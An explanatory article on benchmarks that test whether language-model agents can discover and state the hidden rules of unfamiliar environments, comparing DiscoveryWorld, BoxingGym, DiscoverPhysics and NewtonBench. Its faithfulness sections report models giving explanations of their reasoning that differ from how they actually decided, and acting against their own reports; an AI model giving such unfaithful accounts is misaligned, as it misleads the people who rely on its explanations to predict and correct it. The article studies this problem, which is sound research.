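# Benchmarks that ask agents to state the rules of unfamiliar environments

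## What it means to test an agent's theory of an unfamiliar world

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, connected to software that lets it act. Researchers call this software the harness. It provides tools, memory and a loop in which the model reads a description of its situation, picks an action, reads the result and picks again. Most benchmarks for such agents set a task and count how often the agent completes it. A smaller group, mostly from 2025 and 2026, put the agent in an artificial world it cannot have read about, give it a limited number of actions to learn how that world works, and then ask it to state the rules.

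Hidden rules are regularities of the environment that the agent isn't told and has to discover by acting. A probe is an action the agent chooses in order to learn something. A theory report is whatever the agent says, writes or codes when the tester asks for the rules.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), for example, has 20 text-based game templates whose rules occur in no existing game and sometimes contradict what an experienced player would expect. The agent receives a goal and a list of available actions, plays five episodes (ten in the harder games), and gets a score after each one. In one game it has to work out which actions lead to a promotion, and knowledge of real workplaces doesn't help. The rules are new because a model that has read about a familiar game such as chess can recite the rules without making a move, so a correct answer would not show whether it can learn rules by exploring.

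It also matters that the agent gathers its own evidence. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) contrasts this with passive rule learning, in which researchers give the model a fixed set of examples and ask what rule produced them. An agent that chooses its own probes can fail by reasoning badly from good evidence or by never collecting the evidence it needed. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of the field, follows the philosopher Charles Peirce in describing discovery as a loop: form a hypothesis that would explain the observations, derive what it predicts, check the prediction against new observations, and start again. Asking the agent for the rules shows only its final hypothesis.

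### A door, a lever and a blue tile

An invented example makes it easier to see what asking an agent to state a rule can and cannot measure. A room has a door, a lever and a floor of blue and grey tiles. The door opens only when the lever is up and the agent is standing on a blue tile. The agent can move the lever and give the command "open" from anywhere in the room, and it gets twelve tries at the door. The tester then asks it to state the rule. Afterwards, the agent gets one try in a second room, where the blue tiles are in different places.

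Correctness is agreement between the theory report and the true rules. If the rule is "the lever must be up and the player must be on blue", then a report of "the lever must be up" is incorrect because it omits the second condition. Rule use is success on tasks that require the rules, whether or not the agent can state them. Here the task is to open the door in the second room, which is held out because the agent did not see that room while exploring. Consistency is agreement between the theory report and the agent's own choices, even if the theory is false. Faithfulness also requires the report to describe the information that actually produced those choices.

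Suppose we test four agents. Agent A reports the true rule. In the second room, it raises the lever, walks to a blue tile and opens the door. Agent B writes the same sentence, but in the second room it repeats the steps that last worked in the first (lever up, two steps forward, open). Those steps now end on a grey tile, and the door stays shut.

Agent C reports that only the lever matters. Every tile near its starting point in the first room happened to be blue, so none of its twelve tries contradicted this idea. In the second room, it raises the lever and tries the door from the grey tile it is standing on. Agent D also reports that only the lever matters, but it raises the lever, crosses the grey tiles to a blue one and opens the door, so its choices follow a pattern that it doesn't report.

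| Agent | Theory report | Choice in the second room | Correctness | Rule use | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lever up and blue tile | Goes to a blue tile, then opens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Lever up and blue tile | Repeats old steps, tries from grey | Yes | No | No |
| C | Lever up | Tries from grey | No | No | Yes |
| D | Lever up | Goes to a blue tile, then opens | No | Yes | No |

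A correctness score only separates agents A and B, which stated the rules correctly, from C and D, which did not. A and B both get full marks, although only A acts on what it wrote. C and D both fail, although C's report predicts its behaviour and D's does not.

Adding a score for rule use helps less than the table suggests, because it doesn't show whether an agent acts on the theory it reports. If D tried the door from randomly chosen tiles and failed, it would have a false report and a shut door, exactly like C, even though its report had no bearing on its moves. An agent with a true report can also fail because it miscounts its steps. Consistency between report and action therefore has to be measured separately, using a diagnostic choice, where the stated theory and a rival theory lead to different actions. When the lever is down, the agent should raise it under either theory, so its choice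 is uninformative. When the lever is up and the player is on grey, an agent following C's theory would choose "open", while one following the true rule would walk.

Real agents that perform better at tasks do not always know more about their environment. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out tasks in text-adventure games full of rooms, keys and locked containers, then quizzed them on where things were and what state they were in. GPT-5.1 completed 68.75% of the tasks and answered 50.23% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B completed only 34.38% of the tasks but answered 58.55% of the questions correctly, so task performance did not predict which model would do better on the quiz. The comparison is a little loose because the answer key depends on the agent's route. If an agent never visited the relevant room, the correct response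 is that the question has no answer. The quiz also tests facts about a layout more than general rules.

### Why a consistent report may still be unfaithful

Two different processes could produce the behavior that makes agent A look like the good case. The agent may apply the rule it wrote down, or it may search its log for the most similar situation in which the door opened, recreate that situation, and compose a rule only when the tester asks for one. The stated rule and the moves are the same either way, but the rule describes how the agent chose its moves only in the first case.

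Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case of this kind, which researchers found by examining the internal computations of the company's model Claude. The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, where one estimates the rough size of the sum and another determines the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the correct answer, it describes the standard school method of carrying the one, which is valid but is not the method it used.

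The usual definition of faithfulness, from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue against judging faithfulness by comparison with correct answers, because a faithful explanation of a mistake is possible and useful. By that standard, agent C's false report may be entirely faithful. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and so differs in some way from what it explains.

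Behaviour alone cannot establish that an agent's report is faithful. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) examined tests that had been presented as measuring faithfulness. Most of these tests change the input and check whether the model's answers and explanations still agree, without examining what happens inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that such tests measure self-consistency, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. In the door example, the mismatch in B and D counts against the faithfulness of their reports, while the match in A and C leaves open whether theirs are faithful. The question remains open in the wider field too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, notes that researchers still rely on proxy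 measures whose results can vary across tasks and models.

### What hangs on the difference

People who ask an agent to explain itself usually want to predict what it will do next or to find and correct its errors. Agent C is better than agent B for both purposes. C's report contains its mistake, so a reader who knows about the blue tiles can foresee the failure in the second room and try to prevent it by pointing out the missing condition. B's report gives a reviewer nothing to correct, so B's failure comes as a surprise. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge acts on it.

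Agents that resemble B are easy to find among smaller or older models. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 27B play a game with several buttons of unknown payoff. The researchers told the model to calculate a standard score for each button, which includes a bonus for buttons it has seldom tried, and then press the button with the highest score. The model's written calculation identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed whichever looked best among the buttons it had already tried. Because the researchers supplied the method, the experiment tests whether the model acts on a known procedure and doesn't test discovery.

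A more recent paper, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a map with a key and a locked door. It gives three examples in which the model gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. Three examples don't show how often this happens, and the researchers asked about the direction separately from asking the model to choose a move. But the examples do show that a model can have a piece of information and fail to act on it in the same step.

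The reasons a model gives can also differ from those that seem to drive its choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model, fitted to earlier choices, predicted 80.4% of the choices on new pairs. The attribute the language model named matched the one the statistical model identified as decisive in only 61.0% of cases. Some of that shortfall may come from errors in the statistical model, which Freedman and Toni treat as a reconstruction of the decision and not as the truth about it.

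It is unclear how far to distrust self-reports in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' answers to abstract questions about their own conduct were almost useless for predicting that conduct, with an average score of 0.04, while predictions based only on other models' behaviour scored 0.53. By contrast, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities models state are relatively good measures of the beliefs implied by their behaviour, especially in highly capable models. These results are compatible because estimating probabilities and describing one's own habits are different tasks. Reporting hidden rules is closer to estimating probabilities when the report describes the world, but closer to describing habits when a reader treats it as an explanation of the agent's moves.

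One response is to build the agent so that its theory guides its actions. The agent in *Schema* (2026) writes its theory as a program, checks the program against its history of play and uses it to plan further moves. This makes agent B less likely, but the agent could still override its program. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim to be interpretable by design needs the same testing as any other explanation.

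### Wason's number triples

The idea of comparing someone's tests with their theory long predates language models. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule. To find the rule, they wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and Wason told them after each one whether it obeyed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", and six students got it right on their first announcement. Most of the others announced a narrower rule, such as numbers rising in steps of two. Every triple that fits the narrower rule also fits the true one, so a student who tries only such triples will always be told that they obey the rule.

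The record sheets held both triples and reasons, so Wason could count, for each reason, how many triples from that point on fitted it and how many went against it. The ratio of conflicting to fitting triples averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. The successful students had deliberately tried triples that their own ideas excluded, which the announcements alone could not show.

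The sheets also showed that some students reworded a rule without changing it. One student proposed that the middle number is the mean of the outer two. Told that this was wrong, she tried three more triples with equal steps and announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third, which is the same rule. From the triples such students wrote, Wason concluded that they had changed only their description of the concept. He connected this with earlier findings that people can use a concept accurately before they can put it into words, which is agent D's situation.

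His experiment also shows that "behaviour that matches the theory" means something different during exploration. In the second room, the agent should act on its theory. In the first room, it should sometimes try what the theory predicts will fail, because only such a probe can expose an unnecessary condition, like the students' steps of two. It should also try, in varied circumstances, actions that the theory predicts will succeed, because a failure can reveal a missing condition, like the blue tile that agent C's theory leaves out. Research on the task continues, according to *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes*, a retrospective on Wason's paper. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tests language models on a version of the task.

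### Three questions for a benchmark

A check on an explanation must be able to refute it, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts the requirement, and so it has to rest on something that the explanation cannot shape. For the claim that the door needs a blue tile, the game's own code will serve. For the claim that the agent goes by the tiles, the code is no use, and the tester needs a record of the agent's choices. Three questions therefore apply to every benchmark that lets an agent explore and then asks what it has learned:

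1. Is the theory graded for truth? In the toy world, this means checking whether the report names both the lever and the tile.
2. Is the theory compared with later performance? The tester would look at whether an agent that names the tile walks to a blue one in the second room.
3. Is the theory compared with the exploration that produced it? An agent that never tried the door from a grey tile had no evidence that colour matters, even if its report is true.

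## Written explanations graded against the true rules

The most direct way to test whether an agent understands an environment is to ask it to explain the rules in prose and compare its explanation with the rules the designers built in. Someone has to read and judge each explanation, because two correct explanations can share almost no words and a wrong one can still use all the right terms. The judge is usually another language model, which can also make mistakes.

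### DiscoveryWorld's three scores

*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind. It is a text-based simulation in which the agent walks around a small map, picks up objects and uses scientific instruments. Its 120 tasks cover eight themes, from dating artefacts to tuning a reactor, with three difficulty levels per theme and five variations per level. The science is simplified but realistic, unlike the invented rules of Learn2Play Bench, so general knowledge helps. The agent still has to measure, though, because each variation has new values or objects.

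Every task has three scores. Task completion records whether the agent reached the goal, the process score gives points for relevant actions, and the knowledge score comes from yes-or-no questions about what the agent has written. In one reactor task, the agent has to tune crystals to the right frequency. It earns process points for steps such as picking up the crystals and examining each one with the relevant instrument, a densitometer. The two knowledge questions are whether the agent clearly states that the frequency depends on the densitometer reading, and whether it gives the formula (frequency = 96 × reading + 102).

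For ReAct, an agent that writes down a thought before each action, the testers submitted all the thoughts from the run for grading instead of a final answer. This text can include rules that the agent proposed and later dropped. GPT-4o ran the agents and also graded their texts.

The separate scores catch cases that a single score would hide. On the medium-difficulty plant tasks, where the agent has to work out which nutrients make plants grow, ReAct completed 60% of its runs and scored 0.91 for process but zero for knowledge. On the easiest reactor tasks, it completed none and scored 0.40 for knowledge. There were only five runs of each, so the exact figures mean little. Eleven human scientists who tried the harder tasks completed 66% on average and scored 55% for knowledge. Jansen and colleagues attribute the difference to brute force, because people who were stuck sometimes tried every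 possible crystal frequency, which can start the reactor without revealing the formula.

However, nobody compares the process score with the knowledge score. An agent that guesses that density matters without ever using the densitometer earns the knowledge point and loses some process points, but the totals don't show that it had no evidence for its claim. The process score also measures how closely the agent follows the designers' idea of a good investigation, rather than how well it tests its own hypothesis. An agent that carefully tests whether temperature matters gets no more credit than one that points the thermometer at crystals for no reason. The scorecard already records which instruments the agent used and what it claimed, so a tester could check whether each claim followed a relevant measurement.

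In 2024, the best agent completed 38% of the easy DiscoveryWorld tasks and 18% of the hardest. Agents now do much better, at least on the easy ones. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that learns from earlier runs. One model reads a finished run and suggests hidden rules to explain it. Another tests those rules in a fresh copy of the environment, and the harness keeps those that pass. On easy tasks, success rose from 43.8% with ReAct to 93.8%, which is consistent with 7 and 15 successes out of 16. The process score rose from 0.68 to 0.88. The paper doesn't report the knowledge score, so we can't tell from these results whether the agents could explain what they had found.

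The researchers did check the written rules on a different benchmark, a simulation of office software in which actions have hidden side effects. Their own manual audit found that 49 of the 54 rules saved by the harness were fully correct and the other five were partly correct. In one case, the feedback suggested that the software automatically raised the cost of items above $10,000. The agent tried cheaper items and found that creating a record caused the change, whatever the amount. Agent C made no such test when it tried the door only from blue tiles. When the researchers removed the rules from one fully trained harness, the share of tasks it completed safely fell from 75% to 40%.

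### Explanations that another model has to use

*BoxingGym* (2025), from Gandhi and colleagues, has the agent experiment and then write an explanation. A second model uses the explanation to predict what will happen in the environment. The benchmark scores the explanation by the accuracy of those predictions instead of having a grader judge the text.

Each environment is a probability model with three parts: the unknown parameters θ, the experiment d that the agent chooses, and the outcome y. In a psychology experiment, θ might describe how people make decisions, d would be the question put to a participant, and y the participant's reply. A simulator gives the probability of each outcome for known parameters, p(y | θ, d). Someone who doesn't know θ has to average over its possible values, weighted by how plausible each was at the start:

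p(y | d) = E over p(θ) of p(y | θ, d)

This set-up comes from Bayesian optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that judges an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about θ. An environment's designers know the starting probabilities and the simulator, so they can calculate how much an agent could expect to learn from any probe. Testers can therefore grade exploration separately from the explanation, without penalizing an agent for a sensible probe that happened to reveal little.

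Testing the explanation on a reader shows whether it contains enough information to be useful, which a rubric may miss. If an agent in the room with the door writes that "the door depends on the lever and the floor", a lenient grader with a two-item checklist might tick both items, but a reader couldn't tell whether the door will open from a grey tile. The test is also fairer to an explanation with unusual wording, because the reader only needs to be able to use it.

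This method can pass a false theory if the test questions don't expose it. Agent C's claim that only the lever matters, for example, would predict perfectly if every question were about a blue tile. The result also depends on the second model, which may know enough to repair a poor explanation or be too weak to use a good one correctly. The method also can't detect cases like agent B's, where the agent didn't act on its own explanation.

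### DiscoverPhysics

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) asks for both an explanation and a prediction. The benchmark has 22 simulated worlds in which particles move under unusual laws. In some, a force fades sharply with distance or reverses over time. Others contain invisible particles or an extra dimension. The designers have published 11 worlds and keep the other 11 private so that models can't train on them.

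The agent has up to 16 rounds. In a typical round it places test particles, sets their starting speeds and charges, and chooses when to measure them. The simulator returns their positions and velocities, with some random noise in the positions. The agent can also propose a law and have a tool adjust its constants to fit the data so far. At the end it submits a short explanation in prose and a Python program that predicts how particles move. (Some benchmarks ask only for an equation or a program.)

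The program has to predict the paths of particles that the agent has never seen. Its error is the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions, divided by the variance of the true paths:

normalised error = mean squared error ÷ variance of the test trajectories

A normalised error of 1 is about what a program would get by predicting that every particle sits at its average position. Claude Opus 4.6 grades the explanation from 0 to 10 against a rubric written by experts, and the researchers divide the grade by 10. To pass a world, an agent needs a normalised error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9 in the same attempt. Wiemann and colleagues say these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

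In "yukawa", one of the published worlds, the attraction between particles fades exponentially beyond a certain distance. A perfect explanation covers both this fading and what each of the two particle properties does, and gives the distance as roughly 1 to 4 (the true value is 2). An explanation that includes the fading but gets a number badly wrong scores 7 to 9. One that describes an ordinary attraction scores 4 to 6.

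### One world from probes to grade

The "oscillator" world shows how much depends on the choice of experiments. One particle stays at the origin and the agent releases another nearby. The true acceleration towards the origin is about

0.8 × (p₁/p₂) × cos(πt/2) ÷ r

where r is the distance, t is the time, and p₁ and p₂ are properties that the agent can set. The cosine makes the force attract until t = 1, repel until t = 3 and then attract again.

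Wiemann and colleagues describe two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 that differ only in the random seed. In both, the model began by measuring across a wide range of positions and times. In the first run, it noticed that the velocities went up and down, so in round 2 it measured over much longer periods. In round 3 it concluded that the force itself changed with time and requested a fit. It checked the fit in round 4 and submitted a correct law.

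In the second run, the model guessed from the early part of the motion that the force was constant in time and weakened with distance as 1/r, then took measurements over very short times. At t = 0.1 the cosine is 0.988, so the force has changed by only about 1%, which is hard to detect through the noise. After its request for a fit failed with an error, the model tried even shorter times, and it submitted the constant force in round 5. Like agent C, it had a false theory that its own experiments gave it no reason to doubt.

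The paper includes a graded explanation of this world by a different model, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 described a central force that falls as 1/r, with a strength of 0.8 p₁/p₂ and a factor of cos(πt/2) that makes it cycle between attraction and repulsion every four time units. The judge checked the 0.8 against the true value, 5/(2π) or about 0.796, and gave the explanation 10 out of 10. The program's prediction error was zero to four decimal places.

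### What the eleven models achieved

Wiemann and colleagues gave each of 11 models five attempts at every world. In the table, pass@1 is the expected share of worlds passed in a single attempt, and pass@5 is the share passed at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Explanation score | Normalised error | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
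| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.23 | 3.1 | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.22 | 1.6 | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.10 | 14.1 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50%, meaning it passed 11 of the 22 worlds at least once. It would pass about a quarter of them on a single attempt. GPT-5.5 passed eight worlds, although its typical error was a fifth as large as Claude's. The strongest models did worst in worlds where something was hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension.

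Models with lower prediction error don't always give better explanations. The small model gpt-oss-20b had a lower error than GPT-5.4, but its explanations scored less than half as high. Wiemann and colleagues put more weight on a comparison of the two leading models, in which the one with the lowest error does not have the best explanations. But their explanation scores, 0.61 and 0.59, each have a standard error of 0.03, so the difference could easily be chance. The two models also ran at different default reasoning efforts, high for Claude Opus 4.7 and medium for GPT-5.5.

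### Chosen and random experiments

Wiemann and colleagues also tested whether agents choose useful probes by running a version in which the computer picks the particles' starting conditions at random. The agent still sees the results and proposes laws. If it does as well as when it picks the conditions itself, its choices weren't helping.

Both leading models did better when they chose for themselves, and the advantage was larger for Claude Opus 4.7. The open-source models did about equally well either way. This comparison gives some evidence about exploration, which most benchmarks ignore, but it measures the average value of an agent's choices, not the reasons for them. An agent could beat random placement by spreading its particles sensibly, without having a hypothesis. The comparison may also miss decisions like those in the oscillator world, since the description mentions random starting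 conditions but not random measurement times.

With budgets of 2, 4 and 8 rounds, GPT-5.5 had better explanations and lower error than Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after about four rounds, while its error kept falling. Claude Opus 4.7 improved steadily on both measures and overtook GPT-5.5 on explanations at 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants without rethinking it.

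That could be true, but the same curves would appear if GPT-5.5 found most of what it could within four rounds and so had less left to gain. The transcripts could help separate these explanations if someone counted how often each model changes the form of its law and how often it changes only the numbers. The paper doesn't report such a count.

The failure analysis in the paper's appendix gives mixed support at best. It covers every attempt in which the program missed the error threshold on the 11 published worlds, which was 30 of 55 attempts for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 of 55 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 classified these failures, including its own, by summarising each transcript and then choosing one main cause from a list of seven.

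| Main cause of failure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Program broke down when particles came close together | 2 | 8 |
| Experiments didn't separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Program didn't match the explanation | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warnings from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped experimenting too early | 3 | 0 |

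The nine failures in the first row fit the idea that GPT-5.5 gets stuck on the wrong law. In one world with three hidden kinds of particle, it ran four fits in a row that stopped improving at a poor level and never tried a different kind of law. But an agent can also fail to consider the right law because the idea never occurs to it. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, accounts for 11 of the 12 failures in the rows for stopping early and for failing to separate rival hypotheses. In one run in the oscillator world, it submitted a constant force after two of the 16 rounds.

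A more basic problem is that the analysis includes only programs that predicted badly. Evidence for the claim that GPT-5.5 fits the data well without understanding it should come from runs where the program predicts accurately but the explanation is poor.

### When the explanation and the program disagree

An agent in DiscoverPhysics states its theory twice, in prose and in code, and the two versions can contradict each other. The judge grades only the prose and the simulator tests only the code, so neither score measures whether the two agree. An agent has to do well on both to pass, which rules out most serious contradictions in passing attempts. In failing attempts, the two versions can differ in any way.

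The five failures in the fourth row of the table show that this happens. In the yukawa world, Claude Opus 4.7 described the right force but wrote code that assumed the source was always at the origin, so the program failed when the source was somewhere else. In another run, it tied the strength of the force to the constant that sets how quickly the force fades. When the evaluator fitted the program to the data, that constant moved from 0.5 to 0.275 to compensate for the wrong strength. These five cases were found only because someone was looking for why programs failed, and nobody checked the runs with accurate programs in the same way.

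The fitting step can create a mismatch between the explanation and the tested program even if the agent is careful. In the world with an extra dimension, gpt-oss-120b explained that drag slows the particles and set the drag constant to 0.09. The evaluator's fit reduced it to about 0.011, so the program the simulator tested had much less drag than the explanation described.

Some programs failed even though they were consistent with the written explanation. In the world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of five GPT-5.5 runs identified the force correctly but failed because their numerical methods couldn't handle a test particle passing straight through the centre, where the calculated force becomes enormous.

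A consistency test could borrow the idea behind *BoxingGym*. A second model would read only the agent's prose and write its own program, and the tester would compare that program's predictions with those of the agent's program. If the predictions matched, the agent's prose and code would agree. But the test would not show whether the agent's experiments followed from its theory, because the agent writes both the prose and the code at the end.

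### How far to trust the judge

A Claude model graded all the explanations, including those from other Claude models, so it may have favoured its own family. Wiemann and colleagues accept that relying on one judge is a weakness and say that averaging over several would be better. They also point out that the judge rated GPT-5.5 above Claude Opus 4.7 at three of the four round budgets, which would be unlikely if it were biased towards Claude models.

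This is a reasonable argument against a large bias, but a small one could still matter at 16 rounds, where the two models differ by only two hundredths. If GPT-5.5's explanations were clearly better at the low budgets, the judge could have added a few hundredths to every Claude score without changing the order there.

A judge can also get the physics wrong, as one of the printed examples suggests. In the "fractional" world, the force comes from an unusual field equation called a fractional Laplacian. Qwen3.5-397B described an inverse-square force with a constant of about 0.16, and its program predicted the test paths almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.0005. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10, partly on the mistaken grounds that the ordinary equation produces an inverse-square force in two dimensions. The ordinary equation gives a force that falls as 1/r, as the judge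 itself wrote when grading the "gravity" world.

The explanation may in fact have been right about the force. In two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian of order α gives a force proportional to

1 ÷ r^(3 − 2α)

When α is one half, this is exactly an inverse-square force with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. The paper doesn't give the value of α, and the test particles may have covered too small a range of distances to tell similar laws apart. Still, the agent seems to have lost marks for giving the force without the equation behind it. A reader could probably have made very good predictions from the explanation.

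The judge isn't always so strict about names. In a world where space pushes everything outwards, as in an expanding universe, it gave full marks to an explanation that described the push correctly but never called it a Hubble flow. Such differences in grading can decide whether an explanation passes, because the pass mark is 9 out of 10. Experts wrote the rubrics, but Wiemann and colleagues don't report having people grade a sample of the same explanations, so there is no estimate of how often the judge is wrong.

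### Later agents on DiscoverPhysics

Newer harnesses have raised the explanation scores. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026), one model ran experiments and another wrote short lessons from the finished runs for later attempts. In the two worlds tested, Claude Sonnet 5's average explanation score rose from 0.516 to 0.853 in the oscillator world and from 0.580 to 0.916 in "circle", where a ring of particles moves under a fractional force.

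Claude Opus 4.6 was again the judge. Any bias towards Claude matters less here, because the comparison is between two versions of the same agent. The content of the lessons is a bigger concern. The researchers wrote them using training runs and tested them on separate ones, but if a world's law stays the same from run to run, a lesson can simply state it. In the oscillator world, an agent that only looked up its past attempts scored 0.822, nearly as high as the agent with lessons. In the circle world, looking up past attempts didn't help at all, so the lessons must have added something there.

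*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the agent keep several rival theories. Each is a structural causal model, which lists the variables, which ones affect which, and an equation for each effect. The agent looks for an experiment for which the theories predict different results and records those predictions before running it. It then revises the theories that were wrong and checks the new versions against all the earlier data. With GPT-5.5, the explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.75, and the share of worlds passed at least once in five attempts rose from 27% to 64%.

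These figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones. Zhao and colleagues say they used 22 worlds, but every pass@5 figure they report is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests they may have used only the 11 public ones. One run they describe also reaches round 59, beyond the original limit of 16.

Their tests of the separate parts of the system are more informative. The explanation score fell from 0.75 to 0.47 when the agent chose experiments at random, and to 0.48 when it kept its theories as free text. So in this harness the theories help to choose the experiments, and removing that link removes the entire gain. But the harness enforces the link, so the result doesn't show that an agent would use its theory in the same way without the harness.

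The long run, which took place in the yukawa world, also shows how hard it can be to say what the true rules are. The agent first proposed a plain 1/r force and later added the exponential fading. In round 59, it replaced the distance r with √(r² + ε²), which keeps the force from becoming infinite when particles meet. Zhao and colleagues compare this with a model from nuclear physics, but Wiemann and colleagues had added a small softening term to keep the simulator stable. The agent had probably discovered this feature of the software, which is a real regularity of its world even though it isn't in the yukawa rubric.

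Finally, Zhao and colleagues gave these causal models to Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model that had failed every world without help. With theories developed by GPT-5.6 Sol, its explanation score rose from 0.31 to 0.74 and it passed 64% of the worlds at least once. This resembles the test in *BoxingGym*, since a second model could make accurate predictions from a theory it hadn't discovered. A high explanation score therefore can't establish which model discovered the rules. Neither the main results of this study nor those of Chandra and colleagues include a check of whether the agent's prose agrees with its program.

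## Theories submitted as equations or working programs

Anyone can run a theory written as an equation or a program to get a prediction for any situation, without first having to interpret its wording. A tester can check the theory on new cases, as in DiscoverPhysics, or on the experiments the agent used to arrive at it. Most testers only use new cases, or have a judge decide whether the theory has the right form.

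### Altered laws of physics

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes known laws to create 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. For instance, gravity might weaken with distance as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². A model that recites Newton's law will be wrong, but knowing that forces usually depend on masses and distances still helps.

The agent chooses input values, such as two masses and the distance between them, and reads the result. In the easiest tasks, the result comes directly from the hidden law. In the others, the law is one part of a larger system, and the agent has to work backwards through the system's other equations, which it knows. At the end, the agent submits a law, which gets two scores.

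Symbolic accuracy is the share of submitted laws that have the same form as the true one, whatever the values of their constants. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which reuses these tasks, a language model decides whether the forms match, and the agent's law can be either a formula or a program. The other score is predictive error:

RMSLE = √(mean of [log(ŷ + 1) − log(y + 1)]²)

Here y is the true result and ŷ is the predicted one. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) computes this error on 5,000 inputs sampled from a distribution specified for each area of physics, so the test doesn't use the agent's own probes.

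The table gives symbolic accuracy for three of the 11 models in the October 2025 version of the paper, each with and without a tool for running code.

| Model | All tasks, no code | All tasks, with code | Hardest tasks, no code | Hardest tasks, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.9% | 69.6% | 29.9% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 62.0% | 13.9% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | 37.6% | 4.9% | 2.1% |

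Running code raised the weakest models' scores from below 10% to between 12% and 16%, but slightly lowered the strongest models' overall scores. Zheng and colleagues suggest that weak models use code for arithmetic, while strong ones use it to fit a formula early and then settle for one that is good enough. As evidence, they counted phrases in the models' reasoning, treating "what if" and "alternatively" as signs of exploring, and "confirm" and "refine" as signs of polishing an existing idea. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could run code once, the share of exploring phrases dropped sharply.

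They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. A count of phrases measures how a model writes, and a model could write "alternatively" many times while testing the same narrow range of inputs. A tester could get better evidence from the inputs by checking whether the model tried new distances or masses after its first fit or only adjusted the formula.

Models with similar symbolic accuracy can also differ in predictive error. With code, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-235B found the right form 34.3% and 35.1% of the time, but their predictive errors were 1.70 and 2.29. Measurement noise lowered GPT-5-mini's symbolic accuracy but left its predictive error fairly stable. Its symbolic accuracy fell by 13–15% at a noise level of 0.0001 and kept falling as the researchers raised the noise to 0.1. The model was apparently submitting more laws that had the wrong form but predicted about as well.

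### Given data and chosen data

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much models gain from choosing their own data rather than only receiving it. They had models reverse-engineer three types of black box: programs, formal languages and mathematical equations. Models that only received examples stopped improving before they reached the level of an ideal Bayesian learner, which extracts all the information in each example. Models that could also choose inputs did better.

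The researchers then gave one model the inputs another had chosen, along with the results. This showed that the improvement came partly from choosing the inputs, not only from having better data. One plausible reason is that a model picks inputs to resolve its own uncertainties, which may differ from another model's.

A model that recognises a system needs fewer probes, which complicates such comparisons. *PhysGym* (2025), by Chen, Piękos and colleagues, therefore controls how much the agent knows about a physics problem before it starts experimenting. If an agent finds an equation only when the variables have names such as "mass" and "velocity", it may be remembering the equation instead of inferring it.

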